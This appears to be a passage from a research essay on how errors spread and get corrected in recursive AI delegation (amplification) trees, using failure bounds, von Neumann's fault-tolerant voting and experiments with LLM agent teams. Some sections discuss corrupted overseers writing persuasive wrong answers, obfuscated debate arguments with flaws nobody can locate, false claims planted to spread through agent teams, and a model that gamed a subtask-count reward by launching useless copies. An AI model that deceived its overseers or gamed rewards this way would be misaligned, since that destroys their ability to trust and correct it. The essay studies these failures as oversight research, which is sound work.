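All of these chains pass on a text, whereas an overseer in a tree writes a new and usually smaller question. Some recent AI systems also write questions this way. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model on a crafting game in which making one item may require making several others first. Training tasks had four to six levels of such requirements, and the hard test tasks had seven to nine. The model that could delegate to copies of itself solved 88% of the hard tasks, compared with 20% for a model that worked alone.

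These results also give a rough check on whether deeper work goes wrong more often. The delegating model failed about six times as often on the hard tasks as on tasks at the training difficulty (12% compared with 2%). But the hard tasks also took about six times as many steps (694 compared with 109), so failures per step hardly changed. The step counts come only from tasks that the lone model also solved, so the comparison is loose. Still, a steady failure rate per step is what one would expect if the questions at every depth were alike.

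The subtasks were probably alike. Gandhi and colleagues observe that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the parent task, but that many real tasks require delegating quite different kinds of work. The prompts were even more uniform in the million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved, since every move's prompt came from a fixed template. Designers who can use a template may be able to keep r close to 1, but nobody has a template for splitting an open-ended question about economic policy.

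Training can also fill a tree with unnecessary questions. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the model for the number of subtasks that its copies completed, it launched more and more copies on easy, unneeded work, and its success rate eventually collapsed. Rewarding the proportion of successful subtasks avoided this. An overseer would rarely fail on these questions, so the average failure rate could be very low even if the tree accomplished nothing.

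Unfamiliar subjects are a harder test. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on lists of facts to look up, such as the publication years of five books. A model could either search the web or send each item to a copy of itself that could search. Some facts were old enough for the models to know already, and others were too recent.

| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
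|---|---|---|
| One model with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Every item delegated | 77% | 66% |
| Model chooses whether to delegate | 74% | 64% |

When the model delegated every item, it often added wrong details to its requests about recent facts. Testing only the older facts would have missed this and made delegation look harmless. In one request, the model misidentified a new book, *The Calamity Club*, as a film and instructed its copy to find the release year of the best-known film with that title. The subquestion was clear and ordinary, but useless. A copy that found such a film would have made no mistake of its own, because the error was one level up, in the request.

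Delegation can also go wrong when the parent leaves out information it has. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coding agent saw only what the coordinating agent wrote to it, and those messages left out the name of the data field that held a contract. The coding agent guessed at other names, and the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

Measuring how often this happens at each depth is difficult because the subtasks that agents invent rarely come with a right answer. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, point out that the subtasks also differ from one tree to the next, so below the root there is no natural group of attempts to compare. To get comparable attempts, for part of their training they copied the state of the task at the moment of delegation and had the model attempt the same subtask several times. Testers could estimate θ(x)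 for deep questions in the same way if they had a reliable judge of the answers.

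## Whether one bad answer reaches the top of the tree

How far to trust the final answer depends on whether errors spread up the tree, as well as on the failure rate at each depth. A person who asks which transit system a city should build reads only the root's answer. A wrong ridership figure nine levels down affects that answer only if it also makes the answer at every level in between wrong.

### A bound on the risk at the root

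The calculation uses the failure rate p and the pass-on probability s, which is the chance that one wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong. We write e_k for the chance that an answer with k levels of the tree beneath it is wrong for any reason.

1. A leaf has nothing beneath it, so e₀ = p.
2. An overseer one level up can fail on their own, with probability p. Each of the b subanswers can also be wrong and spoil the result, with probability s × e₀. The chance that at least one of these things happens is no more than the sum of their chances, so e₁ ≤ p + bs × e₀.
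3. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so e_k ≤ p + bs × e_(k−1).
4. Substituting each line into the next, up to a root with d levels below it, gives

P(root is wrong) ≤ p × [1 + bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)^d]

Each term covers one level of the tree. There are b^k overseers at depth k, and an error by any one of them reaches the root with probability s^k, because it has to survive k steps.

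If bs is below 1, the terms shrink and the total stays under p / (1 − bs), however deep the tree is. If bs is above 1, each extra level adds a larger term than the last. For the example tree, with p at one in a million, the results are:

| Pass-on probability s | bs | Chance that the root is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | at most 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 | at most 10 in a million |
| 0.2 | 2 | at most about 1 in 1,000 |
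| 0.4 | 4 | at most 35% |
| 1 | 10 | practically 100%, if failures are independent |

Every row has the same 1,111 expected failures. When s is 0.05, those failures and the wrong answers they cause total at most about 1,170, so most errors go no further than the overseer who made them. Even ordinary human error rates might be tolerable. With p at 1%, the tree would contain about 11 million failures, and the root would still be right at least 98% of the time. If s were 0.2 instead, and errors were independent, the root would be wrong about 82% of the time.

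The value of s also determines which failures matter. When s is 0.05, half of the risk comes from the overseer at the root, and the thousand failures expected among the leaves add only about two in a billion. When s is 0.2, half of the risk comes from the leaves. Designers who can check only some of the answers should therefore start at the top if bs is below 1, but cannot neglect the bottom if bs is above 1.

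The product bs is the average number of subanswers that would each, if wrong, ruin the answer above. A tree can grow safely if bs is below one. With 1,000 subquestions per overseer, three levels and s at 0.05, the bound is about 13%. Wide trees are probably less dangerous than this suggests, because s would fall as b rose if a single answer matters less to an overseer who reads a thousand.

The bound allows failures to be correlated, but it assumes that several wrong subanswers together do no more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. This assumption might not hold, because an overseer who spots one bad ridership figure when nine others contradict it may well accept ten bad figures that agree.

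### Questions that tolerate a wrong part

Suppose an overseer estimates total ridership by adding up ten routes of similar size, and one figure is 20% too high. The total is then only 2% too high, which will rarely change the choice between two transit systems. Summarising can also remove errors. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. A mistake about a minor character in one chapter may disappear, because a summary of the whole book has no room for that character.

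In a task like a proof, however, one false step can leave the conclusion unsupported, so an error is harmless only if the overseer above catches it. If overseers caught 60% of wrong subanswers, as inspectors did with the errors in Panko's spreadsheets, s would be 0.4 and the root's risk could be as high as 35%. Overseers would have to catch more than 90% to bring bs below 1 in the example tree.

Experiments with language models show a similar difference between tasks. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team unreliable. The team's performance fell by 22.6% on programming, 9.9% on mathematics, 5.4% on judging texts and 4.7% on translation. The smaller drops may partly reflect looser scoring, because a slightly wrong translation can still earn most of the marks. Huang and colleagues also note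 that other agents often overlook errors in subjective tasks, because these tasks have no strict standard of correctness.

The loss also depended on the team's structure, with performance falling by 23.7% when agents worked in a line, 10.5% when they talked as equals, and 5.5% when one agent stood above the others. The smaller loss under a top agent may not carry over to amplification trees, because that agent usually saw several attempts at the same subtask and could compare them, while an overseer who splits a question into ten different parts has only one answer to each. Having agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct their messages recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more fragile teams. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are weak by current standards, so the ranking of tasks is more informative than the percentages.

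### Answers written to persuade

An honest mistake is as likely to be obvious as subtle, but a corrupted overseer can choose a wrong answer that looks right, invent evidence for it, and anticipate the objections of a reader who thinks exactly as they do. They may also repeat the argument that corrupted them. If the overseer above reads it, they fail too and may pass it on. In either case, s could be close to 1.

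Even very rare corruption could then matter more than all the honest mistakes. Suppose that overseers in the example tree make an honest mistake once in a million consultations, with s at 0.05, and become corrupted once in a billion, with s at 1. The mistakes add at most two in a million to the probability of a bad final answer, while corruption ruins the final answer 67% of the time. If each overseer had an even chance of resisting a corrupted answer, that probability would fall to about 0.24% at most, which is still more than a thousand times what the mistakes add.

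A reader commenting on Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification suggested that it makes an assumption of this kind, that the result is corrigible only if every part of the tree's deliberation is. This assumption sets s to 1 for changes of motive, and it explains why Christiano expected each round of splitting to multiply the failure rate by the number of decisions combined.

The rule is probably too pessimistic as an estimate of harm, though it makes sense as a standard of trust, since nobody can be sure what a saboteur has contributed. A corrupted leaf asked how many people ride the number 12 bus may not know the root question or which wrong number would do the most damage. If the reply has to be a number, the leaf also can't include persuasive text. A saboteur one level below the root would know much more and could write at length, but the example tree has only ten overseers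 at that level, compared with a billion leaves. So s may be close to 1 for corruption near the top and much lower near the bottom, where most of the failures are. This argument is weaker if overseers answer in free text, because a bad input could then spread upward without anyone intending it.

### What training does to an overseer's mistakes

In a real system, a model learns from the tree's answers after each round, which may make failures more or less common. Richard Möhn, whose work Christiano funded, set out to measure this effect. He started from the program that Christiano and colleagues had used for their puzzles and deliberately made the overseer fail. In small trial runs on easy tasks, the model became more reliable than the amplified system that trained it.

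A likely explanation is that random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. If the teacher is right 90% of the time and gives scattered wrong answers otherwise, a model that always outputs its most likely answer can be right nearly every time. It would still copy any mistake the teacher makes consistently. A model that samples its answers would also reproduce some of the scattered mistakes.

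If this effect is reliable, halving the error rate in every round of training would move the threshold from bs = 1 to bs = 2, because each round would cut the growth from splitting in half. But Möhn had little evidence for the effect. He reported that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the program or were useless because of his own errors. He left alignment research in 2020, before running the reinforcement learning experiments he had planned.

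### Errors in teams of language models

Experiments on teams of agents now provide more direct evidence of how far an error travels. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams built with six common frameworks and counted how many agents relied on it. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

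Xie and colleagues describe the spread much as an epidemiologist would. In each round, an agent that relies on the claim has a chance β of convincing each agent that reads its output, and an agent that already relies on it has a chance δ of giving it up. A small error grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025, so agents adopted the claim easily and almost never dropped it. This condition resembles the threshold at bs = 1, but the settings differ. The agents read one another's messages repeatedly, so an error had many chances to spread. In a tree, each answer goes up once.

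In two frameworks where a manager coordinates workers, a false claim that started with the manager reached the whole team. But when it started with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A subanswer going up a tree is more like a worker reporting to a manager. If s were between those two rates, bs would be between about 1 and 1.6, and the bound on the root's risk would be between 9 and 170 in a million. The comparison is rough because the infection rate covers the whole team, not just the manager's conclusions.

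A manager can make an error such as asking a subquestion with a false premise, which may mislead every overseer below. The bound already covers this case as one failure by the manager, because everything those overseers produce has to go through that manager.

Even when s is constant, the number of errors can grow with the number of links. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave a false claim to one of six copies of Grok 4.3 and varied how many other copies it could send messages to. One third of the copies that received the claim adopted it, whether the first copy had two, four or five neighbours, so the average number of neighbours misled rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67. The test's design produced the one-third rate, because the copies saw a reliability score for each source and always followed the source with the higher score.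 The experiment therefore doesn't measure how easily the model is misled in ordinary use.

Niu and colleagues also prove that extra links do not necessarily speed up the early spread of an error. If each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its recipients, the threshold is the same for any number of links. A similar principle would protect a wide amplification tree if each overseer divided a fixed amount of trust among the subanswers.

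Designers could try to measure these effects step by step instead of assuming one value of s. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then combined the estimates along the paths between agents. Like the bound for a tree, their formula sums powers up to the length of the longest path, but it uses a matrix in place of bs. Across three models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the structure of the team. The formula was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their exact size. About 100 measurements for each agent's role gave fairly stable estimates, so testers might be able to estimate the risk in a large tree without running all of it.

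In the same experiments, errors did more damage when they reached many agents at once. When one agent received false information, the teams' average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. An amplification tree would face the larger effect if a false statement in the root question were copied into subquestions throughout the tree, where many overseers would read it.

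A single average for s can be badly misleading. *ValueFlow* (2026) examines how a change in one agent's values spreads through a network. A simple formula based on a pass-on rate and the agent's position in the network explained only 12% of the variation in how far the change spread. The formula did worst when one central agent combined everyone's work, as each overseer in a tree does.

An average s can mislead. Suppose s is 0.05 everywhere except in one of the ten branches below the root, which is a long proof where any error is fatal. The average s is then 0.145, for which the bound gives a risk of about 90 in a million. But the proof branch alone has about 111 expected failures, so its conclusion is almost certainly unsound. The root has a one in 20 chance of being misled by any one bad branch, so it goes wrong about 5% of the time.

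Some published figures on error growth also need careful reading. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* includes a proof that splitting a task among n agents multiplies the chance of failure by at most n. The paper quotes measured amplification factors of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. Those factors come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), where they refer to the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues found that teams gave wrong results only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

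The effect varied greatly between tasks. On financial research, where agents could search different sources at the same time, a coordinated team cut the error rate from 65% to 37%. On the planning task PlanCraft, teams scored far below a lone agent, partly because dividing a three-step job into pieces used up the agents' limited computation. Errors passing between agents were therefore not the only cause of the loss.

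### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In all these experiments, the researchers knew where the error was. An overseer has to judge an answer without knowing whether the tree below it contains an error, and may be unable to find one even if they are sure it exists.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in *Debate update* when they tested debate, a method related to amplification. In debate, two debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller claims for a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

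Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. Together the claims imply that the number is prime, so at least one of them is false. But the honest debater cannot say which one without finding a factor, and that is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge for long, because the argument looks suspicious. They found subtler examples for all the physics questions they were studying.

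A dishonest debater can pick a plausible subclaim that would have about a 50% chance of being true if their answer were wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat this many times. This produces many relevant false claims, none of which stands out, that together can support almost anything.

An amplification tree can split a question in a way that leads to subquestions the model cannot answer reliably. Someone who looked at a sample of the consultations would find almost nothing wrong. They might have to check the whole tree to tell it apart from one that reached the right answer. Barnes and Christiano think this could be an important limit on both amplification and debate.

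They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. If one false step in the example tree would ruin the result, checking a thousand consultations at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding it. If the result could go wrong only when at least 1% of the consultations were flawed, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a flaw. A low s therefore protects the root and greatly reduces the number of checks needed. But a corrupted overseer can deliberately split a question so that every part is essential, which means designers cannot treat s as a fixed property of the question.

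*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop such arguments from winning. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign modest probabilities to all the subclaims, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

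The method can also reject good arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim. For example, an argument that needs 1,000 independent steps to all be right has a 90% chance of being sound if each step is 99.99% certain, but only 37% if each is 99.9% certain. Few people could tell those two levels of confidence apart. An estimate that averages 1,000 figures is more stable, because equally small changes in the figures would hardly change the average.

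Stability is therefore similar to a low value of s. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require it for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe, because an honest estimator can still win on average against a false but unstable argument. An early version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six researchers later found and corrected. This shows that even a short proof by specialists can contain a flaw that its first readers miss.

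### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have completed very large proofs without a false step by having a computer check them, even though formal mathematics would seem to be the worst case for a tree, since any false step can invalidate a proof. In 2014 Thomas Hales and his collaborators finished Flyspeck, a project begun in 2003 to check Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres.

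A project like this does not need every contributor to be unusually careful, because a proof-checking program tests every step against fixed rules and rejects any that do not follow. A contributor, whether a person or an AI system, can fail thousands of times without the failed attempts becoming part of the finished proof. In terms of the bound, s is still 1 for any false step that gets through, but almost none do. A persuasive explanation does not affect the check, so a corrupted contributor has no advantage over one who is merely wrong.

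Flyspeck also led to corrections in the published proof, but the theorem was still true. Even in mathematics, an argument can contain a mistake and still reach a correct conclusion. People who write proofs usually have reasons to believe each result beyond the exact wording of the argument, and can often repair a faulty step when someone points it out.

A checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended, and nobody can formally state which transit system would serve a city best. But many of the smaller questions in such a tree involve arithmetic, code or logic that a program could check. If programs could guarantee nine of every ten subanswers, only one per overseer would remain at risk, and bs could not exceed 1 even if every remaining error were fatal. The example tree's chance of failure would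 then be at most 10 in a million, instead of close to 1. The unchecked answers would include most of the value judgements, where a corrupted overseer has the most room to persuade.

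## What the theory of computing with faulty parts shows

A proof checker can protect a very large proof because the checker almost never fails. An amplification tree often has no such part, since the only available check on an overseer's answer may be another overseer. John von Neumann studied the same problem in machines in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were published in 1956. He proved that a machine can be reliable even if every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct the others, provided that failures are independent and each part's failure rate is below a threshold.

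### A vote whose voter can fail

The formula for a vote among three overseers, 3p² − 2p³, leaves out the risk that the votes are miscounted. Suppose three parts answer the same yes-or-no question, and each answer is wrong with probability q. A fourth part, the voter, reports the majority answer, but with probability p it fails and reports the opposite.

1. By the same formula, the majority of the three answers is wrong with probability m = 3q² − 2q³.
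2. A working voter passes on a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)m.
3. A failing voter turns a right majority into a wrong report with probability p(1 − m).
4. Adding these gives the chance that the report is wrong:

new q = p + (1 − 2p)(3q² − 2q³)

To repeat the process, engineers would build three independent copies of the whole arrangement and put their reports to another vote. The new q then takes the place of the old one. Starting from answers that are wrong 20% of the time, the error rate changes as follows:

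| Voter's failure rate p | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.03% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 50% |

If the voter fails 20% of the time, each vote makes the report less reliable. At an error rate of 50%, the report is no better than a coin toss, and von Neumann called such results irrelevant rather than incorrect.

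The threshold between the two outcomes is a failure rate of 1/6, or about 16.7%. Suppose the error rate is just below one half, at ½ − x. A three-way majority vote widens the gap from x to about 1.5x, but the voter's own failures, which occur at rate p, multiply the gap by 1 − 2p. The gap grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2p) is more than 1, which means p must be below 1/6. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends von Neumann's calculation to larger votes, which can tolerate higher failure rates. In a vote among five, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.875 and the threshold rises to about 23%.

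Below the threshold, the error rate settles at about p + 3p², slightly above the voter's own failure rate, p. More votes can't lower it further, because the final report comes from a single part that can itself fail.

### Combining answers as well as preserving them

These votes only preserve an existing answer. A useful machine must also combine different answers, and errors build up when it does. If a part needs three different inputs, its output is wrong with probability up to p + 3q. The bound for an amplification tree grows in the same way when bs = 3.

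Von Neumann therefore followed each combining step with a vote. He showed that the error rate can stay below a fixed limit if each part fails less than about 0.73% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.41%, the final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, however many steps the machine takes.

This first method was impractical because each additional step tripled the number of parts. A calculation with 160 successive steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

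In von Neumann's second method, a bundle of parallel wires carries each message. The message is yes if at least 93% of the wires are active and no if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. When parts fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions two or three times in ten billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make each operation about 1,600 times more reliable. He considered the method possible in principle but impractical with the technology of the time.

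### Thresholds and costs

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that 1/6 is the exact threshold failure rate for formulas built from parts with three inputs. A formula is a machine in which each part sends its output to only one other part, so it has the shape of a tree. If every part fails at least 1/6 of the time, no arrangement of them can reliably compute complicated functions, but if they all fail at the same rate below 1/6, some arrangement can.

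The positive half of this result assumes that the failure rate is constant and precisely known. Hajek and Weller call such parts "reliably unreliable". If parts may sometimes fail less often than their stated rate, the guarantee covers failure rates only up to about 8.4%. The lower figure is the better guide for overseers, because people's error rates vary with boredom, time pressure and the time of day.

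An overseer in the example tree reads ten answers rather than three. *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1988) proves that formulas built from parts with ten inputs cannot work reliably if the parts fail 45% of the time or more. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) measures how quickly information decays as it passes through noisy parts. Its results lower the limit for ten inputs to about 34% and show that reliable circuits built from noisy parts need more successive steps than circuits built from perfect parts. Careful people make mistakes far less often than 34% of the time, so these limits don't rule out a reliable tree.

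The number of extra parts needed depends on the task. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that for almost all yes-or-no functions, a machine with faulty parts needs only a constant multiple of the parts a perfect machine needs. In the worst case, the multiple grows with the logarithm of the machine's size. One such case is parity, the question of whether an odd number of the inputs are yes, where changing any single input changes the answer. An earlier published proof that parity requires this logarithmic increase had questionable steps, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved the result in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*.

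Redundancy also takes time. In *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986), alternating one computing step with one correcting step roughly doubles the length of a calculation, and works for parts that fail up to 1.6% of the time. More reliable parts need fewer corrections. At a failure rate of 0.1%, von Neumann's approach uses about 31% of the steps for correction, but the theoretical minimum that Hajek and Weller cite is 0.2%. A method that needs far fewer correcting steps might therefore exist.

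### Adding votes to the example tree

Suppose every answer in the example tree is yes or no, the pass-on probability s is 1, and overseers fail once in a million consultations.

Under von Neumann's first method, three separate copies of the tree below would answer each subquestion, and another overseer would report the majority answer. Each reported subanswer would be wrong about once in a million times, which is how often that overseer fails. The root relies on ten such reports and on its own overseer, so its answer would be wrong about 11 times in a million. This takes about 27 trillion consultations. Voting only at every second level hardly changes the risk and reduces the total to 90 billion.

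Letting overseers share answers reduces the work to six consultations for every original one. Three overseers work on each question, and three voters each read all three answers. Each voter then reports to a different overseer in the group above. An overseer can go wrong through their own failure or through any of the ten reports they rely on, so the chance that an overseer goes wrong is about 11p. The group goes wrong only if at least two members do, which has a probability of about 3 × (11p)².

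| Arrangement | Failure rate p | Consultations | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No votes | 1 in a million | 1.1 billion | practically 100% |
| Separate copies, vote at every level | 1 in a million | 27 trillion | 11 in a million |
| Separate copies, vote at every second level | 1 in a million | 90 billion | 11 in a million |
| Groups of 3 that share answers | 1 in a million | 6.7 billion | 4% |
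| Groups of 5 that share answers | 1 in a million | 11 billion | 2.5 in a million |
| Groups of 41 that share answers | 1% | 91 billion | 2% |

The last row uses a realistic rate for ordinary human mistakes, at which small groups would not be enough. For example, separate copies with three-way votes work only if p is below about 0.08%, but careful people get a single action wrong 0.1% to 5% of the time. With groups of 41, a 2% risk remains, and about half of it comes from the last voter.

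Once the groups are large enough, a much larger tree needs only slightly larger groups. A tree ten times larger would need groups of 47 instead of 41 to keep the risk about the same. Without votes, the overseer would have to become ten times more reliable.

### Overseers in place of gates

The calculation for the example tree treats overseers as the simple parts, or gates, of a computer:

| In the machine | In the amplification tree |
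|---|---|
| Gate | An overseer who turns subanswers into an answer |
| Wire | A question or answer that passes between overseers |
| Voter | A further overseer who reads several answers and reports one |
| Circuit diagram | The way in which the overseers split the question |

Faulty gates are a good model for overseers' lapses on questions with short, definite answers. An overseer who occasionally misreads a ridership figure is much like a gate that occasionally gives the wrong output. Overseers needn't all be equally reliable, because Pippenger's 1986 model requires only that each part's chance of failing stay below a fixed limit, whatever has happened to the other parts. A bad input violates this condition because it makes most copies fail at once.

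Von Neumann's calculations assumed that parts fail independently, though he wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine. His second method also needed the wires in each bundle to be shuffled at random, since otherwise errors might persist instead of averaging out.

Answers also have to be comparable. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends the theory to messages with more than two possible values. The extended theory could cover an overseer who picks one of five transit routes, but a page of advice has no fixed list of possible values.

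A corrupted overseer could also give a persuasive wrong answer, whereas a faulty wire can't affect how the voter weighs its signal. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI systems but excludes general debate between language models, because the messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

The circuit diagram is the weakest part of the comparison. Von Neumann's method adds redundancy to a design that would work if every part were perfect. In an amplification tree, the overseers create the design as they go. If they forget to ask about disabled passengers, groups of 41 will answer the other questions very reliably, but the final recommendation will still be poor.

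The last voter is easier to deal with. If the answers are numbers or yes or no, an ordinary computer program can count them, and its failure rate is negligible compared with a person's. The user could also see all the final answers instead of one overseer's report.

### A million moves with a small model

MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle, has this kind of mechanical voter. It accepts a move once that move has a large enough lead in votes.

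Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of moves to measure their error rates. They used these rates and the models' prices to estimate which model would be the cheapest for a 95% chance of a perfect solution. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with an error rate of roughly one in 1,000. More advanced reasoning models were not accurate enough to justify their higher prices.

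At that error rate, a solution without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Their formula predicts about one mistake if each move needs a two-vote lead, and about 0.001 if it needs a three-vote lead. They used a three-vote lead, which required at least three model calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. For a task the size of the example tree, a four-vote lead would be enough at the same error rate.

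The first three rounds of voting settled most of the moves, but one took 18 rounds. The model's errors were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long or badly formatted answers as votes, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than if the errors had been independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. The system discarded answers over 750 tokens and those in the wrong format, which removed some of these shared errors.

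The puzzle is a favourable case for voting because each step has one right move, so correct votes match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate before the full run. An open-ended question has no single right answer for votes to match on, and no answer known in advance to measure errors against.

Longer answers also make voting harder. At an error rate of one in 1,000 per move, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would get them all right about 37% of the time. A call that had to produce 10,000 would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, so two copies would almost never both be correct. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call. An overseer's fifteen minutes of reasoning may well contain too many decisions for two copies to match.

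The prompt explained how to solve the puzzle, so Meyerson and colleagues tested how well the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could devise one. They also ran a preliminary experiment in which agents split multiplication problems into simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposed splits and on ways to combine the answers. Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as promising. This second experiment is much closer to an amplification tree, although multiplication still has one right answer.

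### Choosing the number of checkers

Answers do not have to match if several checkers judge a single answer. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a system in which one model writes a draft and n independent checkers each approve or reject it. If at least t approve, the system releases the draft. Otherwise it discards the draft and starts again.

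Let f be the share of drafts that are bad, and let B and G be the chances that a bad draft and a good draft get at least t approvals. If a check costs c times as much as a draft, then

failure rate = fB / [fB + (1 − f)G]

average cost = (1 + nc) / [fB + (1 − f)G]

Watts and Sokol measure cost in multiples of the cost of one draft. To choose n and t, they calculate the cost and failure rate of many combinations. They discard any combination if another is both cheaper and safer, then pick the cheapest one that meets the desired failure rate.

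In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. Individual checkers approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones, and each check cost 29% as much as a draft. Six checkers reduced the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single draft. In a second test, a customer-service chatbot was supposed to keep a password secret, and six checkers reduced the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%.

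Watts and Sokol report a threshold of four approvals in both tests, but their formula reproduces their predictions only with a threshold of three. With four, it gives a failure rate of about 4% on the mathematics problem instead of 15%. The measured rates also fit a threshold of three.

By one estimate, enough checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion. If all bad drafts are equally easy to spot, this would take 50 times as much work as a single draft in the first test and 41 times as much in the second. The estimates rise to 109 and 160 times if some bad drafts are more convincing than others.

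These figures hold only if at least one safe answer is more likely to win approval than every unsafe one. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can then fall exponentially as spending rises, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when there are so many possible answers. If one in 1,000 of the wrong answers to the mathematics problem were as convincing to the checkers as the right ones, adding checkers would never bring the failure rate below about 0.16%. A sample of 62 wrong answers would have a 94% chance of containing none of these convincing ones.

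## Whether copies of one person fail on the same questions

Extra checkers help only if they don't all miss the same errors. A vote among copies of one person can remove only the failures that vary from copy to copy, and the overall failure rate p does not show how many failures vary this way.

### One average, three outcomes

If good overseers always recognise a bad proposal, the overall failure rate of a group of three is the average of its failure rates on all the questions in the tree:

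Σ q(x) × [3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³]

Suppose that a single overseer fails once in a million consultations. Without a vote, the example tree has 1,111 expected failures. With a vote, the number depends on where the risk lies:

| Where the risk lies | Failure rate with three voters | Expected failures, three voters | Expected failures, five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a one in a million risk | 3 in a trillion | 0.003 | practically none |
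| One question in 10,000 has a 1% risk | about 3 in 100 million | 33 | 1.1 |
| One question in a million always defeats the overseer | 1 in a million | 1,111 | 1,111 |

Testers could tell these cases apart by finding questions on which the overseer failed and asking a fresh copy the same questions, but not by measuring p alone. The second copy would fail one time in a million in the first case, one time in a hundred in the second, and every time in the third. In general, the chance that a second copy fails on a question that the first copy failed is Σ q(x) θ(x)² / p.

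Voting increases failures when θ(x) is above one half. If all the risk in the example tree came from questions with a θ(x) of 70%, a three-way vote would raise the expected failures from 1,111 to 1,244. Larger groups would bring the number closer to 1,587, the total if the group failed on every one of these questions.

The right answer needs more than half the votes only when there are two possible answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a proof that, as the number of votes grows, a wrong answer beats the right one whenever each voter is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. So the right answer can win even if an overseer gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered, but it will lose if the overseer gives it 45% of the time and makes the same mistake 50% of the time.

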